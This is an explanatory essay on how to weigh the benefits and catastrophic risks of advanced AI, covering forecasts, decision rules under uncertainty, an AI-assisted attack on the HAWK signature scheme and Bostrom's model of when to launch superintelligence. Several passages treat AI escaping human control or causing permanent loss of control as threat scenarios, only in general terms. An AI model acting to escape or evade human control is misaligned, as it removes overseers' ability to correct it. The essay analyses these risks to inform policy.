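# How to weigh the great benefits and severe harms that advanced AI may bring, and how to keep outcomes open

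## The decision and the terms it needs

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. AI that far exceeds them is usually called superintelligence, although the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, already used "Super Intelligence" in December 2026 for the strongest models that companies have today. Advanced AI might cure most diseases and make nearly everyone richer. It might also escape human control or help someone kill very large numbers of people. Nobody knows how likely these outcomes are, but developers and governments still have to decide what to do.

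### Who decides what

AI companies and governments each make part of the decision. A company chooses what to train, what to release and to whom, and what to use for its own further research. Use in research gets less public attention than release, but a model that is never released can still help build its successor. Governments choose the rules that companies must obey, the treaties they seek with one another and the research they fund. Some choices require both companies and governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that companies that want to slow down together may face legal obstacles that only a government can remove.

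Nobody can decide for all of humanity whether to build advanced AI. A company can hold back its own model but not a competitor's. A government can forbid a release at home, but the same model may still be sold abroad. The sensible choice for each depends partly on what it expects the others to do.

### The range of outcomes

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes outcomes at the good end of the range: cures for all diseases, therapies that return old people to youthful health, and better protection against war and engineered pandemics. A much more modest outcome is a world with faster medical research and growth in which people still age and die. In worse outcomes, the gains come with severe damage that a society can repair, such as a wave of cyberattacks or years of high unemployment. The worst outcome is catastrophe, meaning one from which there is no recovery,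 such as human extinction or permanent loss of human control. The boundary between repairable damage and catastrophe matters most, because people who survive a disaster can learn from it.

A world without advanced AI also has losses. Bostrom puts deaths from disease, aging and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, and he expects the risk from other powerful technologies to grow. This is a good reason not to treat restraint in developing AI as the safe default, but it doesn't settle how those deaths compare with extinction. Humanity continues despite those deaths, and ethical views differ sharply on how much that matters.

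Advanced AI may also bring benefit and harm together, in three ways. The first is that a single capability can do both. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August on a letter about AI and cyber defence, when companies were building models that could attack computer systems as well as they could defend them. No developer can separate the defensive skill from the offensive one, so most of the argument is about who gets access to it.

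Sometimes the gains and losses fall on different people. If a firm replaces its translators with a model, its customers pay less and its translators lose their income. The total can be positive even though the translators are worse off, and compensating them might do more good than delaying the model.

The benefit can also come first and the harm later. Suppose a hospital hands its scheduling and then its diagnoses to AI systems, and results improve for five years. By the time the systems begin to make serious mistakes, the doctors who could have done the work without them have retired. The five good years were poor evidence of safety, because the good results led the hospital to depend on the systems.

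### HAWK and the December findings

A real example comes from cryptography in 2026. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method for checking that a message or website is authentic. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes now in use, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering it as a standard. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Then, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), a company researcher who did not specialize in this branch of cryptography worked with the model Claude Mythos Preview and found an attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

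HAWK's security rests on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and on how hard it is to recognise that grid when it is presented in a different form. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain symmetry of the grid could exploit it. They had not settled whether the symmetry could be found efficiently, and Mythos Preview found it. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but the designers would have had to double the key size to restore the intended strength, which would have removed most of HAWK's appeal.

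Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), the designers withdrew HAWK the next morning. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists HAWK, which nobody had ever deployed, as withdrawn.

The model's share of the credit is less clear than the headline figures suggest. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and a person reached similar results later the same week. The model may have brought the discovery forward by no more than a month or two. Still, the weakness was found before anyone depended on HAWK, which is the purpose of a public review. Willison (2026) quoted the view that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because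 the world is now choosing its new standards.

The same skill is far more dangerous when it finds a flaw in a system people already use. Anthropic had raised that possibility in July and asked how researchers should respond. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, tightened security around their most capable models and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They also moved up the date for switching their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers, from several years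 away to the first half of 2027. The NSA and two other US offices had said three days before the joint statement that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

All three mixtures of benefit and harm show up here. The same skill can be used both to repair and to break. Some people gained while others lost: Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that cryptocurrencies plunged that week while cybersecurity stocks soared. Some of the harm comes late, because a message that was private when it was sent may become readable years afterwards. In *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) relayed the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications.

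Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, criticises the companies' restraint because it leaves outsiders to guess which methods are weak. NIST (2026) urged organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography but, as Soghoian notes, named no algorithm. He fears that panic will produce a rushed migration, which costs more than a planned one and can take important systems down. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) accepts careful disclosure but argues, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, that slowing the research itself would be a mistake, because nobody can count on keeping mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products.) The December findings support her reasoning. If two laboratories separately found weaknesses within a few months, a third probably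 can too, so secrecy gives only limited time to repair systems.

### Five terms

The *expected value* of a policy is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In an invented example where doing nothing counts as zero, a policy has an 80 percent chance of a gain worth 10, a 15 percent chance of a loss of 5 and a 5 percent chance of a loss of 100. Its expected value is 8 − 0.75 − 5 = 2.25, so it looks worth adopting. If three percentage points move from the gain to the worst outcome, the expected value becomes 7.7 − 0.75 − 8 = −1.05, and the policy looks like a mistake. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe to within three points, and the figure of 100 is itself a moral judgement, so calculating expected value seldom settles an argument about advanced AI, but it does help people see which numbers they disagree about.

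A single probability also leaves out time. The *hazard rate* includes it, because it is the chance per month or year that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a month. Adding up twelve months gives 12 percent, which is slightly too high, because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened earlier. With a steady hazard h, the chance of getting through a period t without a catastrophe is e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. For twelve months, ht is 0.12, so the chance of getting through the year is about 89 percent and the chance of a catastrophe is about 11 percent.

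The correction hardly matters over one year, but over ten years simple addition gives an impossible 120 percent, while the formula gives about 70 percent. A hazard that seems tolerable for a month is therefore dangerous if it lasts a decade. The hazard can also change over time. If safety work halves it after six months, the exponent for the year is 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09 and the chance of catastrophe drops to about 8.6 percent.

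An *irreversible step* is an action that nobody can later undo, or that people could undo only by making sacrifices nobody would accept. Publishing the method of an attack is irreversible because no one can make it secret again. An *option* is the ability, but not the obligation, to take a course of action later. By withholding their methods in December, the two companies kept the option of publishing them later, in 2028 for example. Publishing them would have permanently ended the option of secrecy.

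That asymmetry favours waiting, but options can also run out while people wait. Delay has irreversible effects for an organisation that still has to replace its encryption, because nobody can take back messages that an adversary has already stored. DiMolfetta also reported the NSA's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

*Lock-in* is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. People easily confuse it with irreversibility, but an irreversible event can leave most outcomes open. Publishing the attack on HAWK was irreversible, but it locked in very little because eight other candidates stayed in the competition. A government that used advanced AI to make itself impossible to remove would cause lock-in on the largest scale. The term applies whether the remaining outcomes are good or bad, and theorists disagree about which events would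 qualify.

### Why "build it or not" is too coarse

Decisions about advanced AI involve several choices that can be made separately, beginning with timing, though much public argument considers only whether to build it or forbid it. Bostrom starts with a go/no-go model, then replaces it with the question of when to launch, since safety research may lower the risk during a delay while people go on dying of other causes. He treats the launch as a single event for simplicity, but grants that advanced AI may instead arrive through a gradual series of advances and deployments. The best-known case for prohibition is also partly about timing. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban, but Bostrom reads them as wanting humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

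How carefully a developer trains and tests a model, and which safeguards it adds, is a separate matter of manner. Scale is also separate. In September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly while at first limiting the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, so a simple yes or no would not usefully describe whether it released Astra. Reversibility can vary even when everything else is equal. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, but if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them and the company cannot recover every copy.

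The cryptography case shows how independent these choices can be. In the same week, the companies continued the research, held back the results and sped up the repairs.

The case for asking more than whether to build advanced AI depends on a factual premise, that the size of the risk responds to what developers and governments do. There are two serious objections. Someone who believes that any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone has little reason to ask how carefully or at what scale to build it, because neither helps if creation alone is fatal. Competition may also take those choices away, if a company that pauses to test loses its place to one that doesn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) states the premise when he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with fixed odds. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept it only for a much longer delay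 than he has in mind.

If the premise holds, the choices depend on one another, which suggests an order for making them. Before comparing benefit with risk, decision-makers need estimates of the good and bad outcomes and a rule for acting when the estimates disagree. The comparison gives a first answer to whether and when to proceed, but it relies on present knowledge, so the next step is to work out what they could learn by waiting. Waiting is most useful just before an irreversible step, so someone has to identify those steps in advance. The next choice is what to aim for while the final goal is unknown, followed by the pace of development, which depends on that aim. Rivals who may not wait can disrupt any pace, so companies and governments need a view of what rivals will do before they can sensibly decide what to commit to and for how long.

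## Estimating good and bad outcomes, and choosing when estimates disagree

The fullest recent forecasts of AI's effects come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and they answer new questions every month.

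### What the panel expects

The panel forecast harms in May and June 2026 and benefits over the next month. Panelists gave separate answers for two scenarios of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

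| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI disaster killing over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The experts expect rapid progress to add a decade to American lives and also to make a disaster this century about five times as likely. Their estimates under rapid progress imply a yearly risk of disaster of roughly 0.2 percent until 2050 and 0.1 percent after that. They also expect rapid progress to raise growth in rich economies from about 2 percent a year recently to 5 percent by 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of 10 percent or more.

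The disaster in LEAP's question is not quite a catastrophe, because humanity might recover after losing a tenth of its people. The question also excludes a permanent loss of control over AI in which few people die. A world with rapid progress would probably differ in other ways too, so the gap between the columns isn't purely an effect of speed. But panelists said that faster progress itself leaves governments and the public less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before one this large could happen.

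Experts and superforecasters think smaller disasters are likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70 percent and the public 35 percent. But the public is also less optimistic about AI's overall effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 42 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over 20 years, against 57.5 percent of experts. The public may expect AI to have smaller effects, good or bad.

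The benefits also depend on what one measures. Panelists expected the world's average life satisfaction, which was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, to reach only about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI advances. They noted that the financial crisis of 2008 and the COVID-19 pandemic had hardly changed it. A government that measures AI's benefits by economic growth will therefore expect much larger benefits than one that measures them by how people rate their own lives.

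### Hope and fear in the same people

Most researchers who fear a terrible outcome also think a wonderful one is possible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The survey is old, but it shows this overlap better than anything since. Participants had to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task, then divide 100 percentage points of probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. These ranged from extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to extremely bad, such as human extinction.

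The median answer was 10 percent for extremely good outcomes and 5 percent for extremely bad ones, and 64 percent of participants gave some probability to both. A probability of at least 5 percent was given to extremely bad outcomes by 48 percent of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, and to extremely good outcomes by 59 percent of those who thought bad outcomes more likely. Participants also disagreed about what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic: 35 percent chose a slower pace, 39 percent a faster one and 27 percent the current one.

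The wording of a question affects the answers. Among participants asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, 47 percent put it above 10 percent. Others were asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and 51 percent put that above 10 percent, even though the narrower event can't be more likely. Different people answered each version, so the four-point gap could be partly chance. LEAP has had trouble with wording too, and the institute revised its write-up of one early question after critics pointed out that panelists had been predicting the panel's own later judgement, not estimating the probability of the event.

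Who answers matters far more than wording. The organisers of a public event at Harvard put a version of the extinction question to their audience, and the median answer was about 50 percent, where the AI researchers had said 5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is right to put much of that difference down to an audience that chose to attend, though the event also came more than two years later and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes a change to the question. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast in March 2026 for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 percent, with AI contributing about 3 points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). (People in the field use "p(doom)" for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

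Individual specialists differ even more. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), estimates range from Roman Yampolskiy's 99 percent to Yann LeCun's effectively zero. Many of the AI experts in that survey were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Learning more about the subject probably wouldn't close the gap. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the RAND Corporation, that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk.

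### How forecasts have fared

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI capabilities would advance. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they promised within six months generally took six to 18 months.

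Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, also checked his own forecast. In 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026, even though he had expected faster progress than most. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

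Todd traces his errors to two causes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misread benchmark scores. On a steady trend, a score can double from 10 to 20 percent in the time it took to double from 2 to 4, so someone who expects another two-point gain will guess far too low.

Forecasters who underestimated how fast capabilities would improve have not necessarily underestimated harm, because harm also depends on who uses a model, what defences exist and how quickly institutions react. For example, most forecasters expected the same 18 months to bring no large effect on economic output or employment, and Todd counts them right, although many of them badly underestimated what the models would be able to do.

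The best direct test comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists predicted long-run dangers along with many nearer events. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. By mid-2025, 38 of the nearer questions had answers, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate. Short-run accuracy also had no correlation with beliefs about existential risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, so picking the more accurate forecasters would not have shown which estimate of the risk to trust.

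When estimates of catastrophic risk disagree, waiting for more results won't settle the disagreement soon. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent a year and another puts it at 1 percent. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is about 99 percent on the lower estimate and 90 percent on the higher. Someone who began by trusting both forecasters equally should, after those ten years, favour the lower estimate by only about 52 to 48. Favouring it by ten to one would take some 250 years without a catastrophe. And if the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts with what happened.

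Errors about capabilities do affect risk estimates indirectly, because LEAP's experts put the risk of an AI disaster by 2100 at 10 percent if progress is rapid and 2 percent if it is slow. Someone who treats those as the only two possibilities and gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance would estimate the overall risk at 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2, or 3.6 percent. If recent events led that person to give rapid progress a 60 percent chance, their estimate would rise to 6.8 percent, even if they hadn't changed their mind about how dangerous capable AI would be.

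### A risk that depends on what people do

A deeper problem with asking for the probability of an AI catastrophe is that the answer depends on how people build AI. Amodei's objection to treating the risk as a dice roll with fixed odds also applies to surveys, because any single estimate includes a guess about laws, company behaviour and safety research. LEAP's experts, for instance, gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of some AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Their forecasts of disaster presumably take some account of that.

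Suppose two advisers both put the risk from advanced AI at 10 percent. One thinks it is 10 percent whatever anyone does. The other thinks it is 2 percent if developers are careful and 34 percent if they are careless, and gives careful development a 75 percent chance (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 34 = 10). They should give a government opposite advice about safety rules, because the first thinks rules can't lower the risk, while the second thinks that getting careless developers to be careful would cut it from 34 percent to 2 percent.

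Sarma and colleagues make the same complaint about forecasts in general. An official who is told that an event has a 20 percent chance still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance, so they want forecasters to answer conditional questions about different policies. (Language models drafted most of their report, and the researchers directed and revised it.) LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios partly meet this need by describing different speeds of AI progress, but an official also needs to know how a licensing law or a testing requirement would change the risk at a given speed.

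A single estimate can still be useful. A city deciding how much emergency capacity to build can't control how developers train models, so it wants the overall estimate. It also makes sense for someone to give a single high estimate if they think present methods will fail however carefully developers use them.

### Four ways to choose without agreed odds

Suppose a government can speed up AI development, pace it or stop it, but doesn't know how hard it is to keep advanced AI under control. Control might be easy enough to keep even if development is hurried, or it might be possible only with careful development. It might also be impossible with any method that people will find in time.

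The payoffs in the table below are invented. Zero represents a world without advanced AI, where people keep dying of disease as they do now. The best outcome is worth 100 and a catastrophe −100. Pacing delays the benefits, so it scores only 70 if control is easy. If control cannot be achieved, pacing scores −40 rather than −100 because people have some chance of noticing the danger and stopping in time.

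| Action | Control is easy | Control is hard | Control is out of reach | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 100 | −50 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Pace | 70 | 50 | −40 | −40 | 40 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

**Expected value over averaged estimates.** An optimist gives the three states of the world chances of 80, 15 and 5 percent, and a pessimist gives them 10, 20 and 70 percent. Under the optimist's estimates, speeding up is worth 67.5 and pacing 61.5, so the government should speed up. Under the pessimist's estimates, speeding up is worth −70 and pacing −11, so it should stop. Averaging the two sets of probabilities gives 45, 17.5 and 37.5 percent. Speeding up is then worth −1.25, stopping 0 and pacing 25.25, so the government should pace, even though neither adviser's estimates favor pacing over both other options.

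That may be a sensible compromise, and averaging has a decent record. In the 2022 tournament, the group's median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than those of individuals. But that result comes from near-term questions that somebody could score. The choice of average also matters. On the extinction question that the Harvard organisers adapted, the AI researchers' median was 5 percent but their mean was 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high answers. A government has to decide for itself how much that minority should count.

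**Maximin and the precautionary principle.** Under maximin, a decision-maker picks the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Here the government stops. Maximin is attractive because it needs no probabilities, but a government following it would stop even if the chance that control is out of reach were one in a billion.

The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, was reasonable only under three conditions. The probabilities must be very unreliable, the alternatives must include outcomes that people could hardly accept, and people must care little about what they could gain beyond the safe choice. AI plausibly meets the first two conditions. People will disagree about the third, because a healthy thirty-year-old may not mind waiting for a cure that someone else will die without.

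The precautionary principle is a family of rules with a similar motive. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This mild version still lets governments weigh costs, and someone who applied it to AI could well choose to pace. A stronger version puts the burden of proof on the developer, who may not proceed until they show that the activity is safe. In the table that means stopping, because nobody can show which state of the world is real.

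The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle rules out every choice, since regulation has dangers too. Stopping AI would leave other threats in place. If AI progress is slow, LEAP's median expert attributes only about 30 percent of this century's risk of global catastrophe to AI. A defender can answer that imposing a new danger on people who never agreed to it is morally different from failing to remove an old one. I think that answer has some force for a company acting on its own, but less for a government, which is responsible for old dangers as well as new ones.

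**Minimax regret** picks the action whose maximum regret is smallest. An action's regret is the gap between what it earns and the most that any action could earn in the same state of the world. If control is easy, stopping earns 0 and speeding up earns 100, so stopping has a regret of 100. If control is out of reach, speeding up has a regret of 100 and pacing has a regret of 40. The government picks pacing because it has the smallest maximum regret. Unlike maximin, this rule counts missed benefits as losses.

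The rule has an odd flaw, which is that adding an option nobody following it would choose can change its choice among the others. Suppose the government had a reckless fourth option, such as handing all AI research over to AI systems at once, which pays 180 if control is easy and −100 otherwise. This option's largest regret is 150, so the rule would reject it. But it raises the best possible payoff where control is easy from 100 to 180, which raises pacing's regret there from 30 to 110. The largest regret from speeding up is still 100, so under the rule the government should now speed up instead of pacing.

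In **robust decision making**, a method developed at RAND, analysts start with the plans. They test each one against many possible futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and try to repair it. In the table, pacing beats stopping whenever the chance that control is out of reach is below about 56 percent, however the remaining probability divides between easy and hard. Above about 64 percent, stopping is always better. Speeding up can beat pacing only if the chance that control is easy is at least 67 percent, and is certain to beat it only above 77 percent. The optimist and the pessimist can therefore argue about which side of a few thresholds the probabilities fall on, without having to agree on exact numbers.

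Fixing a plan's weakness can matter more than the test that reveals it. Suppose the government adds a trigger to its pacing plan, a warning sign at which it has agreed in advance to stop. False alarms make the outcome 5 points worse where control is easy or hard, but the trigger cuts the loss where control is out of reach from 40 to 10. Pacing is then better than stopping as long as the chance that control is out of reach is below about 82 percent. Sarma and colleagues recommend something similar, with plans for several futures and observable signs for reconsidering them, such as AI systems carrying out more than half of AI research. The benefit of a trigger depends on whether the sign comes early enough and whether the government actually stops. Which plans count as robust also depends on the standard chosen. If the government will accept no loss greater than 5, only stopping qualifies,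 and the method gives the same answer as maximin.

The decision rules disagree less when the stakes are high enough. Someone who counts the lives of future generations might multiply the losses in the column where control is out of reach by ten. Pacing then loses 400 in that column, and its expected value on the averaged probabilities is about −110. Its largest regret is 400, against 100 for stopping, and it beats stopping only if the chance that control is out of reach is below a threshold of 11 to 15 percent. All the rules now favour stopping, unless the government rejects the pessimist's estimate. Much of the apparent dispute over decision rules is about how bad extinction is, and Bostrom's calculation of how much risk is worth accepting starts from that question.

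### Ignorance and regret

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who works on AI governance, said in 2026 that people draw the wrong lesson from not knowing when transformative AI will come. His own 80 percent interval for its arrival runs from about three years to more than a hundred. He fears that a minister who hears this will feel free to assume whichever date is most convenient and carry on as before.

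He compares it to a town near a volcano. Some experts think the volcano could erupt within a year, others that it will take ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan now. It should also start on the earthworks, because it may well have ten years. Planning for only one forecast would be foolish, whether it's the comfortable one or the frightening one. The same reasoning applies when people don't know how large a risk is. If experts give credible estimates from 1 to 50 percent, a government that plans for 1 percent has chosen the lowest estimate, even if it says it is waiting for better evidence.

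Ord also criticises choosing plans to avoid regret. Someone deciding whether to spend five years building an institution may imagine AI arriving in the third year and making the work pointless. Ord grants that this possibility might reduce the project's expected value by 20 percent, or even by half. But if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick one, it is still the better choice by a wide margin. The person would feel awful about having wasted three years, but that feeling would not be evidence that the decision was wrong.

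Ord criticises acting on a feeling that people anticipate, whereas minimax regret compares payoffs and doesn't depend on how anyone feels. His criticism still partly applies to minimax regret, because both habits can let a vivid bad case outweigh what is likely. In the payoff table, the optimist's probabilities favour speeding up by 67.5 to 61.5, and a government that minimises regret would ignore them, which is a mistake if they are well founded. But maximising expected impact requires probabilities, and the government turned to minimax regret because it couldn't agree on any. Ord's point is strongest for an individual choosing between projects, where rough odds are good enough and one person's mistake is a small part of what everyone is doing. He wants different people to prepare for different dates, so that somebody is ready for each.

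### If nobody can predict the long run

All four rules require people to at least list the outcomes and say roughly how good they are. A more radical doubt is that the effects of any large decision spread for centuries and will outweigh everything anyone can foresee. The philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman's life. Sparing her is plainly right, but Adolf Hitler turns out to be one of her descendants. Decisions about AI raise the same doubt. A six-month delay might prevent an accident, but it might also change which country leads, and so change the wars and governments of the next century in ways nobody can trace.

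One reply is that such unknown effects cancel out, because for every chain of accidents that makes the delay disastrous, an equally likely one makes it beneficial. This works for effects as random as the bandit's, but it is less convincing for AI, where people have specific reasons to expect both benefit and harm. Delay gives safety researchers more time, but it may also help a less careful rival. Those considerations aren't symmetric, so there's no reason to expect them to balance exactly.

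A better reply is that some events have lasting effects that we can predict without forecasting the centuries in between. If humanity dies out in 2040, there will be no people in 2400, whatever else would have happened. Someone who wants to influence the year 2400 can therefore concentrate on the risk of extinction over the next few decades. That risk is still hard to estimate. In the 2022 tournament, even the group's median forecasts did no better than simple extrapolation of trends, over barely three years. The reply also leaves open whether the lasting effect would be bad, which depends on how good the lost future would have been. Someone who seriously expects the future to contain more misery than happiness will not find the reply reassuring.

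Decision-makers can also accept the doubt and give the long run less weight. A regulator deciding whether to allow the release of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon doesn't need a view about the year 2400. The risk that the weapon might kill people this decade is reason enough to be careful, just as the needs of patients who are ill now are reason enough to want medical AI quickly. Both reasons would hold even if we knew nothing about later centuries, though the case for accepting a long delay to protect a vast future would be much weaker. Knowing nothing wouldn't favour the present speed of development either, because the distant effects of continuing at that speed would be as unknown as those of slowing down.

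## Calculating whether and when the benefits justify the risk

Bostrom's paper on timing is the most detailed attempt to calculate how much AI risk is worth taking. He compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. Surgery might kill the patient this week, but without it the patient will probably die within months. Bostrom thinks Russian roulette, which other writers have used, is the wrong comparison because someone who declines to play stays safe. Whether and when to operate depends on how risky the surgery is, how quickly surgeons are getting better at it, and how long the patient could live afterwards.

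Bostrom's calculation takes a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts the lives of people who may come to exist. He deferred that view to later work, and this decision led to much of the criticism of his paper.

### Now or never

Suppose humanity must either launch superintelligence now or give it up forever. Bostrom gives the average person alive today 40 more years without it, since world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That chance is about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

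(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. If each year of life after the launch were also twice as good as a year now, the threshold would be 98.6 percent.

The threshold is this high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 percent. If it added ten, which is about what LEAP's experts expect rapid AI progress to add to American lives by 2100, the threshold would be 20 percent. The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only a tenth of people did, the average would still be 176 years and the threshold 77 percent, but the other nine-tenths would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years.

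The calculation also assumes that the worst outcome is death, which counts as zero. If a failed launch were as bad as a successful one is good (−1,400 instead of 0), the threshold would fall to just under 49 percent. Bostrom points out, however, that AI might escape human control without killing everyone, so the tolerable chance of losing control could be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction.

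The 97 percent figure has drawn an obvious objection. In a footnote, Bostrom says that x can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The calculation then treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97 percent of people as equally bad. Hardly anyone would agree to kill 97 percent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. The gamble seems even worse, because humanity can at least continue if 3 percent of people are certain to survive.

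Bostrom replies that the threshold is only the level of risk below which life expectancy goes up, and that calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. He adds that killing a random group of people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same, and that some people would object to the unequal results of such a lottery. The point about life expectancy is fair. The distinction between killing people and letting technology advance may help defend a government that merely fails to stop a launch, but it is a much weaker defense for the company that decides to launch. Lowering the risk from 97 percent doesn't remove the problem either, because accepting a 19 percent risk of extinction still means accepting the expected deaths of about a fifth of humanity.

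### When to launch

Bostrom's timing model calculates how long to delay launching advanced AI, as a patient might postpone surgery until surgeons improve. The model sets yearly mortality at m0 (1/40) before the launch and m1 (1/1,400) after a successful launch. The risk of catastrophe at launch is P, and safety work reduces it at a rate r.

Someone who could launch today has to decide whether to wait a little longer. Waiting exposes them to the death rate m0, and if they die they lose the (1 − P)/m1 years they could have expected from a launch. In return they live through the waiting time, which is worth one year per year, and the risk falls at the rate rP, which is worth rP/m1 years. The best moment to launch is when the cost of waiting equals the gain:

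m0(1 − P)/m1 = 1 + rP/m1

Multiplying both sides by m1 and solving for P gives

P = (m0 − m1)/(r + m0)

People should wait while the risk is above this threshold, then launch. If r is 10 percent, the threshold is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19 percent. A starting risk of 50 percent takes ln(0.5/0.194)/0.1, or about 9.5 years, to fall to that level. If r is 1 percent, the threshold is about 69 percent. A 50 percent risk is already below that, so people should launch at once.

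Bostrom's appendix has the same formula. His table gives a wait of 9.4 years instead of 9.5 because he treats 10 percent as the drop over a whole year, which corresponds to a continuous rate of about 10.5 percent. (The table contains one misprint. For a starting risk of 95 percent and safety progress of 1 percent a year it gives 14.3 years, where the formula gives 31.4.)

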